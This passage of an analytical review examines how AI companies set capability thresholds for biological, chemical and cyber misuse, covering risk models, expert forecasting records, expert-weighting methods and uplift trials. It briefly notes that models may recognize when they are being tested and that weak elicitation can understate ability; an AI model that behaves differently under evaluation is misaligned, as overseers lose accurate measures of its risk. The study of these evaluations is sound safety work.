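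Finally, a computer draws a random value from each of an expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times across all the experts. This produces a spread of possible annual losses. A company could use it to claim, for instance, 90 percent confidence that a model with a certain score would cause more than $1 billion in expected damage a year.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps, so modest help at every step can greatly raise it. If an attack has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, it succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 60 percent, the attack succeeds 13 percent of the time, about twice as often. But if AI makes three steps certain and the fourth remains impossible, the attack never succeeds, and a benchmark covering only the first three would greatly overstate the danger.

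Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. In seven of them, expected damage was higher when attackers used the best AI of October 2025 than when they didn't. The group advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, which rest on limited expert input. Nine of the 43 security specialists it approached agreed to take part, enough for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the others, it had a language model play five experts.

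In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

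In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the damage, the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which by itself lowered the average, so at least part of the apparent reduction comes from the method.

### Weaknesses in the estimates

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) lists what 22 experts at a workshop thought was wrong with models of this kind. Murray was one of its main authors, so the criticism comes partly from the modelers themselves.

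Some of the faults are in the inputs. The participants regarded benchmarks as evidence that a model has an ability, but not of how likely or how damaging its use would be. A benchmark also stops being informative once models solve every task in it, and models may recognize that they are being tested. Experts use their judgment to estimate harm from benchmark scores, so the result depends on how accurate that judgment is. Using simulated experts is circular, because the estimates of AI risk then come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated.

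Other faults are structural. Most risk models assume that their quantities vary independently, but an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Dropping that assumption takes much more work, because somebody must estimate the relationship between each pair of quantities, and five quantities make ten pairs while ten make 45. The most serious shared error may be weak elicitation, which would make every estimate based on the test results too low at once, so averaging across scenarios would not correct it. The risk models also describe a single point in time, whereas defenders and attackers adapt to each other.

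Adding detail to a model does not necessarily help. When data are sparse, small changes in the assumptions can change the result a lot, and a more elaborate model may only look more precise. There are also few outcomes to check a model against, because the catastrophes that most thresholds concern have not happened. Numbers make a model easier to refute in principle, and this could work for common cybercrimes. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change, something is wrong with it. However, AI and the attacks are changing together, and it is hard to tell how much one caused the other. Jackson and her colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its estimate for one step with the result of an uplift trial.

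For thresholds, the biggest problem with these estimates may be that they tend to be too low. A risk model that covers nine scenarios leaves out the harm from all the others, so its total is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. A low total is acceptable for deciding which defense to strengthen first, since two risk models can produce different totals and still rank the defenses in the same order. But a company that wants to show that an AI model is safe needs an upper limit on the harm, which is much harder to estimate.

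### Starting from tolerable harm

Koessler and her colleagues would have companies derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first sets a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and size of harm. The company then uses risk models to work out how a given ability could lead to that harm, and sets the capability threshold where the estimated risk would cross the limit.

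With the invented numbers used earlier, a limit of 500 added deaths a year would allow the chance of success to rise by 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold would be whatever ability produced that rise. If there were really 500 attempts a year instead of 50, the same limit would allow a rise of only 1 in 100,000.

Tests may not be able to detect the level of ability that such a calculation identifies. In Righetti's scenario, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of people who complete the laboratory work, together with the help in planning, corresponds to 12,000 additional deaths. If harm rose in proportion, which is a simplification, a limit of 1,200 deaths would set the threshold at a rise of about one percentage point. By a standard statistical calculation, a trial with about 85 people in each group would probably detect a rise from 1 to 11 percent, but it would need about 2,300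 in each to detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent.

The case for working this way is strong in principle. Koessler and her colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a model could cause great harm, not how likely it was to do so. This can make thresholds too strict when something else would prevent the harm. Measuring biological and cyber risks in the same units would also show whether a company tolerates far more danger in one than in the other. And a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that the risk is acceptable.

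A risk threshold might only partly answer critics who find the present wording too vague to check. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites UK government advice that thresholds should be "specific, testable observations" on which people with the same information would agree. A risk threshold of 500 deaths a year is specific, but two honest analysts could easily disagree about whether a model exceeds it. They are more likely to agree on whether a model helped a group of novices finish a laboratory task. That is a good reason to keep capability thresholds as the trigger, however they are set.

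The objection is that the estimates are too weak. The Frontier Model Forum took this view in February 2025, and Koessler and her colleagues largely accept it. They add that the necessary information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. They also warn that a strict limit gives companies a reason to estimate risk too low. A company that cannot change the limit can still assume fewer attackers, and the calculation will make that assumption look objective.

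Their compromise is that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. This still seems right, because the estimates published since then have ranges that span a factor of a hundred or more, which makes them too imprecise to determine where a threshold should be. But a company that sets a threshold without numbers is still guessing about attackers and deaths, and nobody can correct those guesses unless the company states them.

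Under the compromise, Koessler and her colleagues would let a company keep a threshold that appears to allow too much risk if the ability brings large benefits or there is good reason to distrust the estimate. The estimates are so uncertain that a company will nearly always be able to find such a reason. If the company had to publish the estimate and its reasons for overriding it, outsiders could see whether it disputed the number of attackers, the uplift or the death toll, or had decided that the risk was worth taking.

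## How accurate expert judgment has been when checked

Researchers can't yet check most of the estimates behind the thresholds, but they can check some related predictions. Twice since late 2024, researchers asked specialists to make predictions about AI and biology shortly before the outcomes were known, and both times the median forecast was far off.

### The virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran both surveys. For the first, it recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. Participants then considered thirteen capabilities that AI might gain, several of which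 raised the median to about 1.5 percent.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The test's questions are about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. Even virologists with internet access averaged only about 22 percent on questions from their own areas. After collecting the forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped create the test, to measure how well virologists did on it. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025.

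The event happened within a few months of the survey, if not before it, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. Some of that error may have come from participants' guesses about how well the virologists would do, rather than about AI. Anyone who expected the top team to score 70 percent would have expected models to take longer.

The jump from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is harder to check against events, because such an epidemic is unlikely in any given year on either figure. If the experts believed their forecasts, estimates should have risen once AI passed the test. Yet in the institute's second survey, at least four months after o3's result, the median forecast was again 0.3 percent. That survey had different respondents and a slightly different definition of the outbreak. Companies had also switched on safeguards in the meantime, and the first survey's experts had thought that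 safeguards could work. Their median was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, but only 0.4 percent if companies also guarded against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An ability may also seem more important in a hypothetical question than it does once AI has it.

### The laboratory trial

The second survey concerned a randomized trial in which Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, tested whether language models helped 153 novices with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12 percent for novices with only the internet and 27 percent for those who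 also had AI. In the trial, 6.6 percent of the internet-only group and 5.2 percent of the AI group completed all three.

Those two results rest on about nine successes in all, so chance could have moved either of them by several percentage points. By a standard calculation, the true success rate without AI could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 percent, which includes the forecast of 12 percent. With AI, the range is about 1 to 13 percent, far below the forecast of 27 percent, so the forecasters were clearly wrong only about how well novices would do with AI.

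The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 percent without AI and 16 percent with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off at 30 and 40 percent, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. But the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double. The virologists mainly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners, perhaps because long practice makes a procedure seem easier than it is.

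With groups this small, the ranking is uncertain. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The closest was the difference between the virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate (p = 0.065). When they repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75 percent of the draws. They call the order robust, which seems too strong if almost a quarter of the draws may have produced a different one. They also warn against drawing definitive conclusions from a single noisy result.

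Survey respondents also estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

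These are small changes for people who had overestimated the AI group's success fivefold. One explanation is that they saw novices' laboratory skill as only part of the danger, and their answers to a hypothetical question are consistent with this. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7 percent instead of 0.3 percent. A fivefold uplift therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. If half of the novices succeeded, the estimate was 1.3 percent. A company's threshold of a fivefold uplift may therefore not correspond to five times the harm, although the relationship between uplift and risk is itself only a judgment.

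### Errors in opposite directions

The experts underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner. The first error makes a threshold seem further away than it is, so a company may set it too high or delay building safeguards. The second makes a given ability seem more dangerous than it is, which lowers the threshold and brings in restrictions too early. The errors don't cancel out, because one is about when models will reach a level of ability and the other is about how much that level helps an attacker. A company could choose a test score that has little bearing on laboratory work and still be unprepared when a model reaches it.

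The virology test is still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a new model's results on the test's text-only questions and describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

Two surveys are limited evidence of a pattern, but an older forecasting tournament had similar results. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 to be resolved. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25 percent, and the superforecasters 10 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, which has to be built and funded. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon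 dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

More recent scoring also finds that most people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent.

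Superforecasters did best on the laboratory trial and worst on AI progress. Both results would follow if they tend to expect little change, in which case their success on the trial would be a weak reason to trust them about the next model. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship to their views on long-term risks. Combining everyone's forecasts helped more than relying on one group. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

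### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method is a common way to combine experts' judgments. Experts answer separately and give their reasons, a coordinator shows them an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and they answer again, often for two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, and seeing each other's reasons lets experts notice what they had overlooked. Murray and colleagues used this method to estimate cyberattack risk.

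Participants in a Delphi exercise may keep their original answers, but they do face pressure to agree, and they may move toward the middle only because others are there. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical paper on childbirth injuries, overstates this pressure by describing Delphi as a way of forcing agreement.

The second biology survey resembled a two-round Delphi study, except that participants also learned the true answer. The range of risk estimates narrowed considerably in the second round, but participants saw the trial results and each other's forecasts together, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from the evidence. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Half of the forecasters now expected between 6 and 7.5 percent of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. That range is only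 slightly wider than the 1.3 points by which a single extra success would move the result in a trial of that size.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s. Unlike Delphi, it tests experts and gives more influence to those who do well. Along with the questions the organizers want answered, experts answer calibration questions, whose answers the organizers already know or will soon learn. For example, one public health panel had to estimate how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

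For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. The expert thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of being below the low number, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one, and a 5 percent chance of being above the high one. An expert is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Over 20 questions, the truth should then fall below the low number about once, between the low and middle numbers about nine times, between the middle and high numbers about nine times, and above the high number about once.

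The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored did. An expert whose range misses the truth four times in 20, twice at each end, scores about 0.62. One whose range misses eight times, four at each end, scores about 0.006. Since anyone could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, a second score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If both experts gave equally narrow ranges and passed the cut-off, the first would get about a hundred times as much weight as the second.

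Such weights can leave a decision to very few people. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated elderly patients' chances of dying, and the only two who were well calibrated, both surgical residents, received 93 percent of the weight. It is not unusual for so few to be well calibrated. *Expert Elicitation*, a review of 33 applications of the method, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

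Performance weights can only be tested fairly on questions that were not used to set them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights using 80 percent of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42. The gain came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted combinations were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

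How much weighting the experts helps depends on what it is compared with. When Cooke and colleagues looked only at the middle estimates, a plain average of the experts' middle numbers had errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted method's and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them. The equal-weight combination's errors were only about 13 percent larger than the weighted method's.

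Much of the favorable evidence comes from the method's inventor and his colleagues, and Colson and Cooke acknowledge that earlier tests by others had conflicting results. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse. It also cites Bolger and Rowe, who think ten calibration questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

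Calibration tests can also wrongly reject good experts when the questions are related. If a panel answers ten questions about oil prices and a war breaks out, good experts may get all ten wrong for that one reason. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimated that 18 to 21 calibration questions in three social science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. In his simulations, a test that should have rejected 5 percent of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent.

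The safest use of Cooke's weighting may be to identify people whose judgments are very poor, rather than to let the one or two best scorers decide. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested the weighting on panels of language models and found its advantage clearest when the panel included unreliable members.

### Which AI questions could serve

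*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* says the ideal calibration question has an answer that nobody knows when the experts respond but that will become known later. AI offers many such questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make checkable forecasts every month. Its questions have covered scores on a hard coding benchmark and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete.

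A company could start weighting its advisers by their answers to such questions, but using only questions about AI benchmarks would be a poor choice. One year of surprising progress could make every answer wrong at once, which is the problem Calleo describes. Benchmark questions also do not test whether an expert understands beginners in a laboratory, which is what the virologists misjudged.

Parry and colleagues came closer to the kind of check a biology threshold needs. They used 12 questions with known answers to identify their 15 best forecasters, a group of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. A better set of questions would draw on several trials and ask how many novices succeed without AI, how many succeed with it, and how specialists score on a new test. Companies could also ask experts to predict the results of their unpublished trials before showing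 them the results. For cyber thresholds, experts could predict how far a new model will get in a test network or how many attacks of a certain kind companies will report next year.

None of these questions would test experts' estimates of how many people would attempt a biological attack. Such attempts are rare, so a panel would have few new outcomes to predict, and skill at forecasting laboratory results may not carry over to forecasting attempted attacks.

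AI forecasters can answer far more questions than a human panel, which makes their accuracy easier to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. But when the institute asked four leading models for the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, their answers ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Its human experts had answered 2 percent to a similar question. Every capability threshold depends on a conditional forecast, which estimates how one event would change the chances of another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts among the tasks that AI forecasters have not yet been shown to do well.

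## Biological and chemical weapons: what uplift studies show

Trials can replace some of the experts' guesses with measurements. Nobody can ethically test whether a novice with AI can build a weapon, so uplift studies compare people with and without a model on a substitute task. Participants write a plan that experts grade, solve biology problems on a computer, or do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. The laboratory work is closest to what the thresholds describe, but it takes the longest to test.

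AI helped people a great deal in some of these studies and hardly at all in others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

### Written plans

Early trials found little uplift, according to the summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In 2024 the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI's trial the same year, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. The models RAND tested dated from the summer of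 2023, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4 after this trial and other tests, and it switched on its ASL-3 protections.

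A plan that earns 2.53 times the points is not 2.53 times as likely to work, because a plan can earn most of the points and still fail if every step has to be right. In groups this small, one or two strong planners can also change the average substantially.

In a trial Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefense had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult virus on which other scientists had already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Anthropic's bar for a notable result was an average below 1.8.

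The best protocol still had two critical failures. Since one is enough to ruin the work, the average can fall from 6.6 to 4.3 without producing a single protocol that works. The count is still useful, because a skilled person can probably find and fix two errors more easily than seven, but it is a better measure of progress toward the threshold than of the distance remaining. The trend is also noisy. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than those who later used its successor, although the earlier group could spread the work over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 working alone, so the biologists using it did no better than the model itself.

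A second trial asked ten biologists of similar training to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. All ten biologists had the model, so the graders had to estimate how much it had helped without a comparison group.

### Amazon's criteria

Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, wrote their rule for turning grades into a verdict before collecting any data. They then had 527 non-experts write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. For the biological plans, participants needed at least one college course in the life sciences but could not have finished a degree in the field. Each participant played a fictional attacker, usually a loner with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 tried to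 obtain material and move it abroad.

About a third of the participants wrote their plans with an unreleased frontier model. The rest had only an ordinary search engine, and half of those came back for a second day to improve their plans with the model. The study could measure how much the model helps people who start without a plan and how much it improves a plan they already have. A pool of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

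To count as material uplift, an improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Experts also had to rate at least 10 percent of the model's help as expert-level, more than 70 percent of the plans had to involve technical instruction from the model, and the plans' estimated chance of success had to exceed the success rate of real plots.

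Only the radiological plans met every condition, and the researchers describe that result as slightly above the threshold. They were least concerned about biology. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, such as avoiding the police, but not the science. Plans in all four domains met the conditions on expert-level help and technical instruction. The developers then added training data aimed at the problem and updated their content filters. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

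The negative results in the other three domains are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the rule would miss a modest gain. Each group had about 45 people, the statistical test was made stricter to account for many comparisons, and a result had to pass twice. The rule mainly prevents false alarms, although with these weapons a missed danger would probably do far more harm than one.

The condition on past success has an odd effect. The researchers took each domain's bar from databases of past plots and nuclear thefts, and compared it with the experts' average estimate for the model-assisted plans:

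| Domain | Past cases | Cases that succeeded | Bar for delivering the weapon or material | Estimate for model-assisted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 plots | 214 uses | 55% | 11% |
| Biological | 89 plots | 23 uses | 26% | 7% |
| Radiological | 42 plots | 3 uses | 7% | 23% |
| Nuclear | 23 thefts or transfers | 4 without recovery | 17% | 8% |

The bar is low in domains where attackers have mostly failed, so a plan can easily exceed it. The radiological plans exceeded their bar with an estimate of 23 percent, which would have been too low to exceed the bar in chemistry or biology. A common bar of 7 percent would have flagged all four domains, and a common bar of 26 percent would have flagged none.

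A limit based on expected harm would be strictest for biology, where one success could kill the most people because diseases can spread. Amazon's bar for biology is instead almost four times its bar for radiological weapons. The low bar also fits poorly with the word "reliably" in Amazon's threshold, since three uses in 42 plots is not reliable in any ordinary sense. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 2 to 20 percent.

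A second set of bars, for causing mass casualties, rests on even less evidence. No biological or radiological plot in the database caused 100 casualties, so the researchers used four biological cases with at least ten casualties and one radiological case with 50. The experts nevertheless gave the radiological plans a 21 percent chance of causing mass casualties. It seems likely that the experts overrated plans that nobody had to carry out, although the plans may have been much better than those of past attackers.

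In biology, the result on mass casualties depended on which experts the researchers believed. Technical specialists put the chance at 2.6 percent, below the 4 percent threshold, while operational specialists put it at 19.6 percent, well above it. The study uses the technical specialists' estimate.

These problems do not overturn the radiological finding, because the test for material uplift compares people with and without the model and does not use past plots. But the finding is awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither still has a threshold for radiological weapons. Both may still be right not to have one if radiological attacks cannot do damage on the scale their policies address. They would have to argue that the weapons themselves are too limited, since they can no longer assume that AI gives little help.

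Chemical weapons have by far the longest record of real plots but very little evidence from uplift trials. Anthropic relied on red-teaming by two specialists to study chemical risks from Mythos Preview. A company that sets a single threshold for chemical and biological weapons therefore relies on evidence that is nearly all biological.

### Computer-based tasks

Problems done on a computer can have known answers, so graders don't have to guess whether a plan would work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of such problems. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and some programming experience, and typically did one longer task each, with up to 13 hours for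 the hardest.

The figure of 4.16, which the abstract presents as the increase in accuracy with AI, is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The difference between the two ratios grows as tasks get easier. From a baseline of 50 percent, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 81 percent, or 1.6 times the accuracy.

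Novices scored much higher on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI (28 percent) than without it (5 percent), and experts averaged 22 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the group without it scored 58 percent and the group with it scored 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key published paper, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's benefit. If so, much of AI's value elsewhere came from finding the right source, and people who already know the literature would gain less from it. The researchers also accidentally left out an instruction, which makes this result less certain.

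The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. People may therefore get more out of a model as they learn to use it, even if the model never changes, and a single test before release would not detect this. Novices using AI were also overconfident. When they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. An error that loses one mark on a test can waste weeks in a long laboratory procedure.

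These results suggest that models would have crossed a threshold based only on expert knowledge by mid-2025, but the companies' thresholds also require a person to make something.

### The laboratory trial

The Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the largest published test of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no relevant laboratory experience, about four fifths of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked by themselves in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, attending up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The only training they received was in safety, plus four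 hours on using language models.

The tasks used low-risk materials and stood in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. After the trial, but before learning who had used AI, they lowered the pass mark for one task because limited supplies had made the original too hard to reach.

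The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group had higher completion rates on two of the three individual tasks. By Active Site's figures, 69 percent of the AI group completed the first task, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. The internet group was slightly ahead on the second, 18 percent to 16, and the AI group led on the third, 18 percent to 12. None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants, though the difference on the first task was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

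The AI group finished the first core task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of the group completed each of the smaller steps that the team tracked, in 21 cases out of 22. The team estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI had helped people get further.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues tried to get more out of these partial results by fitting a statistical model to all five tasks, including a warm-up and an extension. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, which are closer to what a threshold describes, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The data are therefore consistent with anything from a reduction of about 30 percent in the success rate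 to more than a doubling.

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet beginners who could use it did not complete the core tasks more often than those who could not. Expert-level scores on such a test can reasonably serve as an alert threshold, but they would have been too low as a capability threshold, at least for the models of mid-2025.

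The trial is also evidence about harm. Righetti's scenario for GovAI of 12,000 added deaths a year assumed that AI raised the share of people who could do the laboratory work by ten percentage points. By a standard calculation, the trial rules out a rise of more than about seven points for its own participants and models. If harm grows in proportion to the rise, seven points would still mean more than 8,000 added deaths a year. A company could use this trial to argue that its 2025 models fell short of that scenario, but not to show that the added danger was small.

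### What a trial of this size can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The figure 7.85 comes from accepting a false alarm 5 percent of the time and a miss 20 percent of the time.

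If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the part in brackets would be about 0.176 and the squared difference about 0.0044, so each group would need about 320 people. If AI raised the rate fivefold, to 33 percent, each group would need only about 32. With 76 and 77 people in its two groups, the trial could reliably detect only a rise to about 22 percent or more, which is slightly more than a tripling.

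Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, which requires somewhat fewer people, but they reach a similar conclusion. They calculate that they had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and about 75 people in each group would have been more than enough to detect that difference.

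The main difficulty is that successes are rare. Detecting a 1.4-fold improvement takes about 90 people in each group when the baseline success rate is 50 percent, but more than 1,600 when it is 6.6 percent. The smaller steps in the Active Site trial were therefore more informative than the main outcome, although a person who completes most of the steps has still not made anything.

Researchers can't work out how large a trial should be from a policy that refers only to "significant" help. A company that considers a fivefold rise dangerous could test for one with fewer people than the 153 Active Site recruited. If a doubling is already too much, the company would need more than 600 people, and a trial of 153 that finds nothing should not reassure it. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its authors, who wrote in a commentary for METR that a shortage of skilled staff is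 a greater obstacle than money.

The next trial will at least start from a better estimate of the baseline. The same commentary gives a 15-percentage-point rise as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret. About 80 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise of that size.

### Outdated models and bad advice

AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and the models most participants used are now well over a year old. People also disagree about why AI helped so little. If beginners failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better models might change little, but if they failed because the models gave them wrong information, the result will stop being reassuring as models improve.

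In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in the participants' conversations with the models and in their notebooks. They studied the choice of materials and method, a part of the second core task that requires no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 members of the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most people failed at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had also requested wrong materials, and that 27 then used a wrong combination. Another four chose the wrong method. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

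If a better model had steered all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32 percent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. That is an upper estimate, since the people who made the right choices were probably more skilled than the rest. The internet group faced the same planning problem without AI and did about as well, so bad advice from models cannot fully explain the failures.

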